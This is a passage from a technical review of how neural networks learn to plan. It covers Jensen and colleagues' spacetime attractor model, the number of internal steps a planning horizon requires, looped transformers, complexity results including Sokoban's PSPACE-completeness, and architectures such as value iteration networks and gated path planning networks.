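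The hand-built network is also sensitive to errors in its weights. A small positive weight between two distant places lets a plan jump from one to the other, much as a false relation causes errors in value iteration, and a larger β makes such jumps more likely. Jensen and colleagues avoid these jumps by making all the errors in their weights slightly negative. A smaller β would also help, but it would shorten the effective horizon.

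### Making a move and shifting the plan

To act, the agent moves to whichever place it can reach has the most activity in the units for delay 1. In the example it moves to B. The rest of the plan (A, B, C) then has to shift from delays 2, 3 and 4 to delays 1, 2 and 3. This happens partly because the inputs change, with B now the current place and the two rewards one and three actions away. With these inputs, the network would settle on the right path even if it started from scratch.

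But repeating the work is wasteful, and the network could get stuck in an old pattern. To avoid this, Jensen and colleagues switch on extra links for the first 100 internal steps after each action. These links copy each delay's activity to the delay before it, like a conveyor belt. Their main results don't depend on these links.

### Four tasks and two rivals

Jensen and colleagues tested the hand-built network on four tasks in mazes on a four-by-four grid. The goal never moves in the first task, changes only between trials in the second, and moves during the trial in the third, where the agent has to intercept it. The fourth task, the *reward landscape*, assigns every place at every time an independent random reward between −1 and 1, and the agent has six actions to collect as much reward as possible. Taking the largest adjacent reward often leads the agent away from larger ones later. The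 score was the share of trials in which the agent's first action was the best one.

The comparison included two methods that neuroscientists often use as models of the brain. *Temporal-difference learning* adjusts the value of each place after every move, towards the reward received plus the value of the next place. Given 4,000 trials to learn, it solved only the first task, because its values are out of date whenever the goal changes. The *successor representation* stores how often an agent that starts in one place and wanders at random will visit every other place, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these counts by the current rewards gives the values immediately, so it solved the second task as well as the first. In the third and fourth tasks, it averaged the rewards over time and failed, just as any single list of values must fail in the five rooms. The spacetime attractor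 did well in all four tasks.

This result reflects what the methods store more than how they plan, because the two competing methods had no information about time. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that both could work with states that combine place and time. Temporal-difference learning could then handle rewards that change in the same way on every trial. The successor representation would probably handle a single moving goal, but Jensen and colleagues are less sure about the reward landscape, where a random walker near a large reward may also hit many penalties. The exact calculation with one value per place and time would solve all four tasks. The spacetime attractor is one way to plan like this through local updates, and it holds an explicit path when it finishes.

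### Networks trained to choose the best move

Jensen and colleagues also trained recurrent networks in which no unit had an assigned place or delay. Each had 800 rectified units, all linked to one another, and followed the rule

τ Δz = −z + W_in x + W_rec max(0, z) + b + noise,

with τ = 5 and ten internal steps per environment step. The input x contained the current place, the walls and the reward for every place at every future time. Each trial began with five to seven thinking steps, which gave the network 50 to 70 internal steps. After that the reward input fell to zero, and the network had to choose six moves from what its hidden state had kept.

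Jensen and colleagues trained every network in the paper, including all the variants, by supervised learning. At every environment step, the loss favoured the actions that an optimal planner would take. It also penalised the squares of all activities and weights, and included a small term that discouraged overconfident choices. Training ran for 200,000 batches of 200 trials, or 40 million trials. They chose supervised learning because it is more stable than reinforcement learning and because they doubt that the brain learns such representations from reward alone. They expect reinforcement learning to give similar results but didn't test it, so their results don't show that a network would discover this solution from reward.

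The results show what gradient descent can find when it is given the right answer for every move. The loss depended only on the next move, so it did not directly require the network to represent later places. Linear probes could still read the planned place at each future time from the hidden activity. For each current place, Jensen and colleagues trained the probes on trials in which the agent was elsewhere and tested them on trials in which it was there. This rules out a probe that works only by combining the current place with the values around it. A probe trained on activity after one action to read the agent's place two actions later also worked at other times in the trial, as the conveyor belt model predicts.

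Storing a path makes sense for a network that loses its reward input, since six places take less memory than about a hundred rewards. But networks that received the rewards throughout the trial also learned to represent future places explicitly, though only about four or five steps ahead.

Jensen and colleagues looked for a direction in the hidden activity that predicted each place at each delay, keeping the directions as close to perpendicular as possible. They then calculated how strongly the recurrent weights linked one direction to another. Between successive delays, these links correlated with the maze's adjacency matrix at 0.91 ± 0.07, compared with 0.72 ± 0.06 for control mazes. The control correlation is presumably high because all the mazes share the same grid, in which most pairs of places are never neighbours, so the gap between the two correlations is better evidence than the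 0.91 alone. Jensen and colleagues left out the links between delays 0 and 1 because the training answers were always neighbouring places, which could have produced the match on its own.

The trained networks also received their inputs as in the hand-built design, with the current place at delay 0 and each future reward at its own delay. Unlike the hand-built network, they had weaker links between more distant delays, and these links matched the places the agent could reach in the number of actions separating the two delays.

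At some penalty strengths, networks learned only part of the maze, missed links between neighbouring places and performed worse. Their loss was also higher, so training had stopped short of a better solution.

### When no explicit path appears

Networks trained on the static or moving goal did not reliably learn to represent future places explicitly. In only one of them could a probe read the future places reliably across different current places. That network had trained on the moving goal and lost its reward input when the agent began to move, and it still failed badly on the reward landscape. Some of the others encoded whether the agent would visit a place, but not when. The networks trained on the reward landscape could also solve the simpler tasks, but they had larger weights and more activity. The penalties on weights and activity therefore favour solutions that use less of both when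 these are good enough.

In networks of 50 to 800 units trained on the reward landscape, performance improved with size up to about 300 units and then levelled off. Networks began to represent future places explicitly at about the same size. Jensen and colleagues infer that gradient descent does not readily find another solution to this task. That is plausible, but a network of 50 units may be too small for any good solution, so its failure is only weak evidence against the alternatives.

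### Pushing the network towards another path

A probe can read out a path that plays no part in the computation, so Jensen and colleagues also intervened on the network's activity. In a maze with two routes to the same place, one with a reward of 1 at each of three steps and the other with a reward of 0.7 at each, the trained network settled on the better route. They then pushed its activity towards a single place on the other route, two actions ahead. A weak push had no lasting effect on the path that the probes read out, but a strong one switched the whole path to the worse route, including steps that they had not pushed directly. The parts of the plan therefore constrain one another, as expected from the weights.

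After the push ended, the hand-built network could stay on the worse route, but the trained network returned to the better one. So the trained network had only one stable pattern for these rewards, and Jensen and colleagues suggest that it may get stuck in poor plans less often. The test measured the path in the hidden activity rather than the agent's moves, so it is better evidence about how the network forms a plan than about how the plan controls behaviour.

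### Mazes that change

A network can plan in different mazes using the same weights. Jensen and colleagues trained further networks on mazes whose walls changed every trial, giving the walls as input, and these performed nearly as well as networks trained on a single maze. The links between successive delays matched the layout of each maze, although the weights stayed the same.

The proposed explanation is that the hidden state encodes planned *transitions*, such as "in two actions, move from i to j", instead of planned places. The weights link each transition to those that can follow or precede it in any maze, and a wall in the input suppresses the transitions through it, as the gate that closes a door does in a hand-built value iteration network. Probes could read future transitions across different mazes, consecutive transitions had the expected links, and wall inputs specifically suppressed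 the transitions they blocked. Encoding transitions takes more units than encoding places, because each move needs its own representation at every delay and a four-by-four grid has 48 moves between neighbours but only 16 places.

### The reviewers' objections

Two anonymous *eLife* reviewers of the first version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* questioned whether the network is an attractor. One noted that the trained networks run for few internal steps compared with the time their units take to respond. The other asked whether a path would persist without continuous input. The revised paper states that the stable patterns depend on continuous input, and in the hand-built network the path dissolves into diffuse activity around the current place when the reward input stops. The trained networks do keep their plan without that input, but Jensen and colleagues found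 that they hold it in different directions of activity from those in which they compute it. "Attractor" is therefore a loose description of the trained networks. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's announcement, *A new theory of planning* (2025), makes too strong a claim when it says the trained networks solved the tasks "in exactly the same way" as the theory predicts for the brain, though it adds that the theory still needs testing in a real brain.

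The second reviewer also asked whether the trained networks had learned this particular computation, or whether any network whose task involves future steps develops some code for time. Simpler tasks did not reliably produce explicit paths, and each network matched its own maze more closely than control mazes. Both results count against the more general explanation.

The first reviewer also objected that the reward inputs may already contain most of the plan. This partly applies to the moving goal, since the input lists where the goal will be at every moment and the network only has to find a way to meet it. The objection is much weaker for the reward landscape, where the rewards are random and independent of the maze, so the network still has to find a connected path and weigh early rewards against later ones. In reply to questions about where such inputs would come from, the revised paper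 states its assumption that the true rewards are known and gives examples of possible sources, such as instructions or knowledge of a game's rules.

Planning is harder when the agent's own actions change the environment. In Sokoban, pushing a box changes which squares the agent can enter later, so the open squares at each future time depend on the plan. Jensen and colleagues propose that the planned path could open or close later transitions. For example, a plan to pick up a key could open the transition through a locked door. They haven't built a network that does this.

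The second reviewer thought the short planning horizons might be the most important limitation. Jensen and colleagues respond that people rarely plan more than six or seven steps ahead at one level of detail, and they report that their hand-built network can plan further. In ten-by-ten mazes without noise, it reliably found paths of 15 actions and sometimes found paths of 30, after 300 time constants of settling. In these tests, the network received reward input only from the earliest time the agent could reach the goal, which requires knowing the distance to the goal in advance. They also coupled two networks to plan a route of 40 actions on a sixteen-by-sixteen grid. One network chose a sequence of regions, which the researchers had marked out by hand, and the other found the way to the next region.

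## How many internal steps a given horizon needs

The number of internal steps a planner needs depends on how far information moves in each step. If information moves only between neighbouring places, planning for a distant goal takes many steps, however good the weights are.

### Distance sets a minimum

Suppose that in one internal step each unit reads only from units up to r links away. After k steps, its activity depends only on inputs within kr links. Now take two environments that differ only in a reward d links from the agent. As long as kr is less than d, the units at the agent's place have the same activity in both. If the network reads its action from those units, it will act the same way in both, so it needs at least d/r internal steps before the reward can affect the action. In the earlier example, room E is four links from A, and its reward reached A at the fourth update.

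Stacking layers increases r. If three stacked convolutional modules each pass information one square further, and the stack runs three times per environment step, information can cross nine squares before each action.

This is a minimum, and a particular procedure may need far more steps. On an eight-by-eight board, seven rounds of three-by-three convolutions let every input influence every unit. Two squares on either side of a wall are neighbours for a convolution, although the agent may need thirty moves to walk from one to the other. Value iteration passes values only along allowed moves, so in a winding corridor it needs as many updates as the agent needs moves. A component that sums activity over the whole board has unlimited reach, but the sum may show only that a target exists, not how to get there.

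### Searching from both ends

A search can start from the agent and the goal at the same time and stop when the two halves meet. With four actions and a goal ten moves away, each half considers about a thousand five-move sequences, while a forward search considers about a million ten-move sequences. The saving is smaller for a planner that keeps one entry per place. On an open grid, two regions with half the radius together contain about half as many squares as one full-sized region.

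With strictly local messages, the number of internal steps stays the same. If nine rooms in a line are numbered 0 to 8, with the agent in room 0 and the goal in room 8, the two searches meet in room 4 after four updates. The units in room 4 then encode that a route exists, but this information takes four more updates to reach the units in room 0, so the total is still eight.

A readout that takes input from every room at once can finish earlier. If the search from the agent's side carries a label for the agent's first move, that label is in room 4 when the searches meet, and the readout can use it after only four updates. Bush and colleagues report that their trained Sokoban agent searches from both ends, so the kind of readout matters when counting the updates a network needs.

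### Joining relations instead of passing values

Local updates add a fixed distance each time. A network can instead double the distance by storing a relation for every pair of places and joining the relation with itself. Let R(k)(i, j) be 1 if an agent can get from i to j in at most k moves, and 0 otherwise. Then

R(2k)(i, j) = 1 if, for some place m, R(k)(i, m) = 1 and R(k)(m, j) = 1.

In the line of nine rooms, R(1) links each room to itself and its neighbours. The first composition links room 0 to room 2, the second to room 4, and the third to room 8. Three compositions therefore cover the same distance as eight local updates. To choose an action, the network also stores a first move for each pair, copied from the route from i to m.

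Composition takes more memory and computation than local updates, because it stores one number for each pair of places rather than one for each place, and it tries every possible midpoint for each pair.

| | Nine rooms, local | Nine rooms, composition | 64 squares, local | 64 squares, composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that always suffice | 8 | 3 | 63 | 6 |
| Numbers stored | 9 | 81 | 64 | 4,096 |
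| Checks per step | 25 | 729 | up to 288 | 262,144 |
| Checks in total | 200 | 2,187 | about 18,000 | about 1.6 million |

Composition is therefore faster only if the network can do many checks in parallel and has direct connections between units for distant places. For example, the entry for rooms 0 and 8 has to read the entries for 0 and 4 and for 4 and 8. Attention can supply these connections because each token can read from any other, but an ordinary convolution can't. The distance argument still holds, but r now grows at every step.

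The same method works for values. Let V(s, g) be the discounted value at s of reaching goal g. Then V(s, g) is at least V(s, w) × V(w, g) for any intermediate state w, and the two are equal if w lies on a shortest route. With γ = 0.9, a goal eight links away has a value of 0.9⁸, or 0.43, which is the product of two four-link values of 0.656. *GTRL* (2026) traces this idea to Kaelbling's 1993 work.

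Most of the computation goes into trying every midpoint, so a method that already has a good midpoint can avoid that work. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) splits recorded journeys in half repeatedly. A journey of eight moves gives only fifteen segments, which the method joins in three rounds. *Transitive RL* (2025) also finds that the number of rounds can grow with the logarithm of the horizon, but only if the midpoints are ideal. Both methods use composition to learn values during training, but neither shows that a trained network composes relations after it receives an observation and before it acts.

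### Looped transformers

A *looped transformer* applies the same block of attention layers repeatedly, so each loop is an internal step. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a looped transformer can decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph with n nodes by running a two-layer block about log₂ n times. For all nodes i, k and j, one layer checks whether there are short paths from i to k and from k to j, and the other checks whether any k links i to j in this way. The transformer also has 17 layers before the loop and one after it, so a graph of 64 nodes needs six loops, or 30 layers in total.

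The proof assumes that attention falls entirely on the tokens with the highest score, that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, and that some attention heads can read later tokens as well as earlier ones. For n nodes, the input also has n² tokens for the pairs and n³ blank tokens for the intermediate results, or about 266,000 tokens for 64 nodes. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion nodes and describe the limit as practically unbounded. But at that size the table of links alone would have more than 10¹⁸ entries, so memory would limit the number of nodes long before depth did.

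Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with gates that count their inputs. Most complexity theorists believe that connectivity is outside this class. If so, no fixed number of layers is enough for graphs of every size, even if the width grows polynomially. The number of layers may need to grow as log n. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to a model of parallel computing in which all known methods for connectivity in sparse graphs appear to need about log n rounds. This lower bound rests on a conjecture and applies only when the network's width is small compared with the graph.

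In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) give an exact limit for a simplified transformer. Each attention layer multiplies three copies of the hidden state, which joins three stretches of path at once, so L layers can cover 3ᴸ links, and two layers are enough for eight. They also prove that such a network, with nonnegative weights, fails on some graph where two connected nodes are 3ᴸ + 1 links apart. The two- and three-layer models they trained made reliable predictions only up to 9 and 27 links, respectively.

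Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* that being able to reach a node does not guarantee a readable answer. They trained one simplified attention block with three loops on paths of four nodes, then ran it on paths of 16 nodes. Each loop triples the number of links covered, so three loops reach 27 links, more than the 15 needed, but the network gave fully correct answers only at six loops. Its update spreads activity like a random walk, and after three loops too little has crossed the path for the readout to detect. The number of moves needed to spread activity evenly grows roughly with the square of the path's length, but because each loop triples the moves, this only about doubles the number of loops. With more than six loops, the network began to connect separate paths.

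Planning also requires choosing a route. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) construct a transformer that explores a graph one node at a time, writing out each move and backtracking from dead ends. Before each move, it checks whether a neighbouring node can lead to the target within a fixed distance. With k layers, where k is at least 3, this lookahead covers 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ links, so six layers are enough to detect a target eight links away. The layers have different weights, so the transformer uses ordinary depth rather than looping. Ma and Sojoudi note that the check does not guarantee a faster search in the worst case, and that it does not find the shortest route because it accepts any neighbour within range.

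These results are mostly about what weights can do, and the evidence on training comes from supervised learning. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers to track a sequence of permutations, another task that repeated joining can solve. In the best run at each depth, the longest sequence the network could handle doubled with about every five extra layers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights that run their layers four times. They report better performance on tasks that combine several facts, but this doesn't establish whether the models join relations in the way the proofs describe.

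Composition does not speed up some problems, such as working out what follows from rules like "if A and B, then C", which is a P-complete problem. Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, or any fixed power of that logarithm, can't solve P-complete problems unless every problem solvable in polynomial time also has a very fast parallel solution, which most researchers doubt.

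### Two theorems on policies with less computation

In *On Computation and Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ask whether more computation per action always allows better behaviour on some task. They treat a policy as a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) that reads the state as an n-bit string and outputs one of two actions. Let t(n) be a time budget and g(n) a smaller one that grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n).

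Their *Policy Hierarchy Theorem* states that, for some task, a policy with a budget proportional to t(n) is optimal, while every policy with the smaller budget g(n) does arbitrarily worse. Their second theorem, on long horizons, states that, for some task with a goal, the best policy with budget g(n) matches the optimal policy on all training problems but does arbitrarily worse on infinitely many problems with longer horizons.

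Both proofs use the time hierarchy theorem, a classic result from the 1960s that computers with more time can solve more problems. The proof builds a machine D that disagrees with every faster machine:

- Write the description of a machine M as a string of bits, then add a 1 and a long row of zeros.
- Give this whole string to D, which simulates M on the same string for about t(n)/log t(n) steps.
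- If M gives an answer within that time, D gives the opposite answer.

The zeros make the input longer, which gives D more time. If M keeps to the smaller budget, D can finish the simulation once there are enough zeros, and M's answer then differs from D's. So no machine with the smaller budget can compute the same answers as D. Ghugare and colleagues also assume a maximum length for the policies' descriptions, so the same number of zeros works for all of them.

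They turn this into a task in which each episode consists of one such string and one action. The reward is 0 for D's answer and −R for the other. Descriptions are drawn at random, so every policy with the smaller budget has some chance of being given its own description and answering wrongly. Increasing R can therefore make its average reward arbitrarily low. But with descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, the guaranteed chance of this error is only about 1 in 10³⁰¹, so R must be about 10³⁰¹ before the guaranteed average loss reaches 1.

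In the long-horizon theorem, each correct action removes one zero from the string, and the agent gets a reward only when no zeros are left. A wrong action ends the episode. The training strings are all short, so there are finitely many, and a policy can look up the answers in a table in constant time. The same policy chooses the wrong first action on a long enough string that starts with the policy's own description. A longer horizon here always comes with a longer input, unlike in Sokoban, where two levels on the same board may need very different numbers of moves.

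The theorems compare time budgets that grow at different rates as inputs get longer. Increasing N from 5 to 10 doubles the budget but does not change its rate of growth, so the theorems do not show that it would help a particular network. The tasks are constructed only so that machines with smaller time budgets fail at them, and they may not resemble any that an agent would meet. Ghugare and colleagues acknowledge that circuits would be a closer model of neural networks than single-tape Turing machines.

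The proofs also give no reason to expect training to find the policy that generalises, because a policy with the larger budget can use the same table of answers and get the same training reward as the optimal policy. Whether training does find it has to be tested in experiments, which Ghugare and colleagues also ran.

### What the difficulty of Sokoban implies

Hearn and Demaine, in *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems*, prove that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete even without fixed barriers. An ordinary computer could simulate an agent's whole episode in polynomial time if the agent's network size, internal steps per move and total number of moves all grow polynomially with the size of the board. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) supports this for looped transformers by proving that polynomially many loops still correspond to a polynomial-size circuit.

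If such an agent won every solvable level, we could test whether a level is solvable by running the agent and checking whether it wins. Every problem in PSPACE would then have a polynomial-time solution. Almost no complexity theorist believes this, although nobody has disproved it. If they are right, every such agent loses some solvable levels, however well it is trained. This includes any network with a fixed number of internal steps.

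Some of these failures may have nothing to do with planning. A computer can quickly check a solution of polynomial length, so if every solvable level had one, Sokoban would be in NP. But Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and most researchers think that PSPACE is larger than NP. If they are right, some solvable levels have no solution short enough for the agent to finish in the moves it has.

Composition doesn't avoid the problem, because it needs an entry for each pair of states. For a four-box level with 38 million states, 26 compositions would be enough for any solution, but the table would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. A computer can save memory by testing one midpoint at a time and reusing the space, storing only a few dozen states at once, but it then has to repeat an enormous amount of work.

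None of this limits agents on the eight-by-eight levels that Bush and colleagues used. PSPACE-completeness describes how difficulty grows as both the board and the number of boxes grow. With four boxes on a board of n squares, there are at most n⁵ arrangements of the boxes and player, so value iteration can solve every such level in polynomial time. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent that solves almost all the levels it is likely to encounter.

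### Spreading one plan over many actions

When a network carries its hidden state over between actions, as the DRC does, it can keep working on one plan across many decisions. With N = 3 internal steps per environment step, it runs 360 internal steps over 120 environment steps, so a small N does not rule out a long horizon.

Suppose that a goal is 12 links away, information moves one link per internal step, and the agent takes three internal steps before each action. If the agent stands still, the information reaches it in time for its fourth action. If it walks directly away from the goal, it has taken 15 internal steps by its fifth action but is already 16 links away, so the information reaches it only in time for the sixth. Until then, it acts without knowing about the goal. In an open maze this may add only a few moves, but in Sokoban one early push can make the level unsolvable. Thinking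 steps at the start can prevent this by letting the information arrive before the agent has to act.

Carrying the state forward helps only if the stored results remain useful. If the goal is fixed, the value of a location stays correct when the agent moves, so the network can keep improving it. A plan that stores each action by how far in the future it comes has to shift after every action. Pushing a box may open or block a route, which makes the values that depend on that route wrong. If messages travel at most r links per internal step, the correction needs at least d/r steps to reach a unit d links away, and until then the agent may keep following the old plan.

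Ghugare and colleagues suggest that limited computation can make a task behave as if part of it were hidden. In a fully visible game, the board contains everything needed to work out the best move, so an agent with unlimited computation doesn't need memory. An agent with only three internal steps per move can't work everything out from scratch each time, and its memory of earlier computation may lead it to a different and better action on the same board.

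## Choosing an architecture that can learn the update

Before training adjusts the weights, a designer decides which units can exchange information, whether every internal step uses the same weights, how a step combines new information with old, and how much of a known planning method to build in. These decisions affect what the network can compute and how easily gradient descent finds that computation. The main designs date from 2016 to 2024, and newer systems such as looped transformers involve the same decisions.

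### Fixed neighbours on a grid

The *value iteration network* (VIN), which Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses convolutions to run value iteration on rewards that it computes from a picture of the map. A small convolutional network first turns the picture into a reward R(i, j) for every square. Each internal step then applies

Q(a, i, j) = Σ over u, v of [ W_R(a, u, v) R(i+u, j+v) + W_V(a, u, v) V(i+u, j+v) ]

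V(i, j) ← max over a of Q(a, i, j),

where u and v take the values −1, 0 and 1. After K steps, the readout selects the Q values at the agent's square, and one more layer turns them into action probabilities.

In a hand-written version, W_V would hold γ for the neighbour that an action leads to and 0 for the others. A VIN instead learns both sets of kernels (W_R and W_V), the reward network and the final layer, using only the error in the chosen action. The channels a don't have to correspond to real actions, and Tamar and colleagues used ten channels for an agent that could move in eight directions.

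They trained the network by supervised learning on 5,000 random maps, with seven shortest routes for each, and chose K so that information about the goal could reach every square. The table gives the share of attempts on new maps in which the agent reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

| Grid | K | VIN | Five-layer convolutional network | Network whose first layer spans the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
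| 8 × 8 | 10 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 20 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 36 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest maps, the network with the map-wide first layer made slightly fewer errors than the VIN in predicting single moves (9% against 11%), but far more of its attempts failed. Tamar and colleagues conclude that the VIN's errors fall on less important moves. Accuracy per move is therefore a poor measure of planning, since one wrong move beside an obstacle can end an otherwise perfect attempt.

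The learned rewards were strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. Gradient descent had found on its own the same method that a hand-written planner uses to avoid walls.

A VIN can also learn from reward alone. Tamar and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other move. They began with goals one move away and increased the distance as the agent improved, because an untrained agent almost never reaches a distant goal. On new 16 × 16 maps, the VIN succeeded 82.5% of the time and an ordinary convolutional network 33.1%, although the convolutional network had twice as many training iterations. So training on reward can find useful kernels when the designer supplies the maximum, the local links and a suitable K.

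A coarser map can reduce the number of steps. Tamar and colleagues first ran value iteration at half resolution, then passed the result to a full-resolution VIN as an extra input. On 28 × 28 maps, this let them lower K from 36 to 16, and the success rate rose slightly, to 98.1%.

### Links that depend on the map

A VIN uses the same kernels at every square, so it can't represent a wall as a missing link. A designer could instead connect every unit to every other and let training determine the links, as Jensen and colleagues did, but their single-maze networks learned the layout of only one maze.

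A compromise is to keep the neighbours fixed and compute the strength of each link from the map. Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Gated Path Planning Networks* with a "Hyper-VIN", which uses the maze to compute a separate kernel for each square. This extra flexibility allows the network to carry out value iteration exactly, but it also made training harder, and training often missed that solution. In seven runs on 15 × 15 mazes, the Hyper-VIN found shortest routes from 75.1% of squares on average, compared with 85.8% for an ordinary VIN and 94.2% for value iteration itself. Value iteration presumably fell short of 100% because all three used only 20 steps, too few for the longest routes.

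The later *Dynamic Transition VIN* (DT-VIN), introduced in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), succeeded with much the same idea. One small convolution computes each square's kernel from the map around it. With four channels, this takes 324 weights, compared with 36 for fixed kernels. A softmax turns the numbers in each kernel into probabilities. Without the softmax, the gradients exploded and the network failed on every task. Even an increase of 1% per step multiplies values by about 390 over 600 steps. The same constraint might have helped Hyper-VIN.

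### Attention over remembered transitions

A grid network needs a map, but an agent in an unfamiliar place may know only the moves it has already made. Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues designed the *Episodic Planning Network* (EPN) for this situation in *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (2020). In their simplest test, the agent moves around a four-by-four grid of symbols and sees only the symbol at its location and the goal symbol. Collecting the goal earns a reward of 1 and brings a new goal, and each episode lasts 100 environment steps. The symbols change between episodes, so the weights can't store the layout.

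After each move, the agent adds a memory containing the previous observation, the action and the new observation. To choose an action, it attaches the current goal to every memory and repeatedly applies

B ← f(B + attention(B)),

where B is the list of processed memories and f is a small network with the same weights for every memory. Attention lets each memory read from all the others, giving most weight to those that match what it looks for. The agent's current state enters only after the last repetition. A further small network then processes each memory together with that state, and the policy uses the largest value of each feature.

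Suppose the agent has walked right from A through B and C to D, and is now back at A with D as its goal. Its memories include (A, right, B), (B, right, C) and (C, right, D). With suitable weights, the first repetition marks (C, right, D) as one move from the goal, because it ends there. In the second, (B, right, C) reads from the memory that starts at C and is marked as two moves away. In the third, (A, right, B) is marked as three moves away. The agent's state then selects the memory that starts at A, which contains the action "right". Each stored transition plays the same role as a 1 in a relation matrix, and the agent can plan a route to any place that its memories connect.

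Ritter and colleagues trained the EPN with an actor-critic method and gave it no examples of correct routes. After reaching a few goals in a new grid, it took the shortest routes. Earlier agents with memory but no planning module did no better than an agent that explores perfectly but forgets the layout after every goal.

A harder test used neighbourhoods made from Google Street View images, typically with about 12 locations. In a part of Paris it had never visited, the EPN reached 28.7 goals per 200-step episode, while agents with memory but no planning module reached at most 14.5. In the last third of each episode, when less exploration remained, the EPN collected 88% of the reward earned by an agent that always took the shortest route. The training curves show the best run from a large search over settings, so they don't measure how reliably training finds this solution.

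Ritter and colleagues also trained agents with one, two or four repetitions. In neighbourhoods of the training size, with five intersections, two repetitions were nearly as good as four. With seven or nine intersections, the agent with four had a larger advantage. They then froze a planner trained with four repetitions and trained decoders to read the distance between a state and a goal from its output. Each extra repetition, including a fifth and a sixth, let the decoders read longer distances, and the region they could read spread outward from the goal, as values do in value iteration. This is good evidence that the repetitions carry information about the goal, but not that they improve a trained agent's actions, because the agents compared on performance were trained with different numbers of repetitions.

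Attention over every pair of memories takes a lot of computation, since 100 memories require 10,000 comparisons per repetition. A version that reduced this by updating only the 50 most recent memories, while still reading from all 100, kept 92% of the performance in the symbol game.

### Keys and locks in Box-World

Attention can also link objects in a picture. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Box-World, a room of 12 × 12 pixels with locked boxes. A key opens a lock of the same colour and disappears when used. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains a gem. Some boxes lead to dead ends, so the agent has to work out where a key will lead before using it. The agent receives a reward of 1 for opening a correct box, 10 for collecting the gem, and −1 for opening a wrong box, which also ends the level.

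The agent treats each position in its processed image as a possible object and applies an attention block one or more times, reusing the same weights. Zambaldi and colleagues trained it by actor-critic on levels that required opening one to four boxes. It solved over 98% of them, while a control agent with convolutions instead of attention solved under 75%. Applying the block once was enough when dead ends were one box long, but dead ends of three boxes required more applications. That fits the idea that each application lets the agent follow the chain of keys and locks a bit further.

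Without more training, the attention agent also solved over 88% of levels that required six, eight or ten boxes. The control agent solved 5% of those with six and none of the longer ones. The attention agent may have done this without planning further ahead, because if dead ends are at most three boxes long, looking about four boxes ahead is enough to avoid them, however far away the gem is. The attention weights do show that it had learned the right relations, since in one part of the attention layer each key mostly attended to the locks it could open.

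### Using the same weights at every step

The EPN, the VIN and the Box-World agent all use the same weights in every repetition. They therefore need fewer weights, and each training example can improve the rule for every step at once.

Tamar and colleagues also trained a VIN with separate kernels for each step instead of shared ones. On 16 × 16 maps, success fell from 99.3% to 95.6% with all the training data, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of it. They attribute this to the larger number of weights, which need more data. But with ten channels, separate kernels for 20 steps contain only about 3,600 weights, compared with 180 for shared ones, so harder optimisation may be part of the reason. The network with separate kernels could represent the shared solution by using the same kernel 20 times, so the drop in success came from training.

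Sharing weights forces the network to use one rule at every stage, so designers usually add separate layers outside the loop to read the picture and choose the action, as in a VIN. Sharing also doesn't guarantee that the network will work for more steps than it ran in training. If the loss measures only the answer at step N, the network isn't trained to keep that answer at step N + 1. For example, the looped transformer of Yang and colleagues began to connect separate paths after too many loops.

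### Replacing the maximum with gates

Lee and colleagues noticed that a VIN is a recurrent network with some unusual restrictions. Each square keeps only one number between steps, and the only nonlinear operation is a maximum over channels. They found such networks hard to train, with performance that swung during training and depended on the random starting weights.

Their *gated path planning network* (GPPN) uses an LSTM (long short-term memory) unit at every square instead of the maximum. Such a unit keeps a memory c and an output h, and updates them by

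c ← f · c + i · g

h ← o · tanh(c),

where g is new content computed from the inputs, and the gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1, also computed from the inputs. If f is close to 1 and i close to 0, the memory stays as it is, and gradients can pass back through the step without shrinking much. The unit can combine values in many ways, and nothing forces it to pick the best action.

Each square in the GPPN holds 150 numbers in h and another 150 in c, but in the version that Lee and colleagues tested, it receives only one number per step, a weighted sum of its neighbours' outputs. The network receives the map only at the start, so the hidden state also has to store any information about the walls that later steps need.

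Lee and colleagues trained both networks on 25,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares, with the best action at every square as the target. When the agent could move in four directions, the GPPN found shortest routes from 99.2% of squares and the VIN from 93.9%. With 10,000 mazes the gap was wider, 97.8% against 90.3%, even though the VIN has more planning built in and might be expected to need less data. The GPPN reached 95% within five passes through the data, but the VIN did not reach it in 30. In the seven runs that included Hyper-VIN, the standard deviation was 0.2 percentage points for the GPPN and 6.6 for the VIN.

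The GPPN could also use larger kernels, which made the VIN perform worse. With 11 × 11 kernels, which reach five squares in each direction, the GPPN got 93.0% in just five steps, close to the best VIN result. Its advantage in the seven runs may come partly from kernel size, since it used 11 × 11 kernels and the VIN used 3 × 3.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a good path planner doesn't need the VIN's built-in structure. Their maze results support this for short routes. But they tested every reachable starting square and removed many walls at random, so most routes were short, and the average results give little evidence about performance on long ones.

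### Training hundreds or thousands of steps

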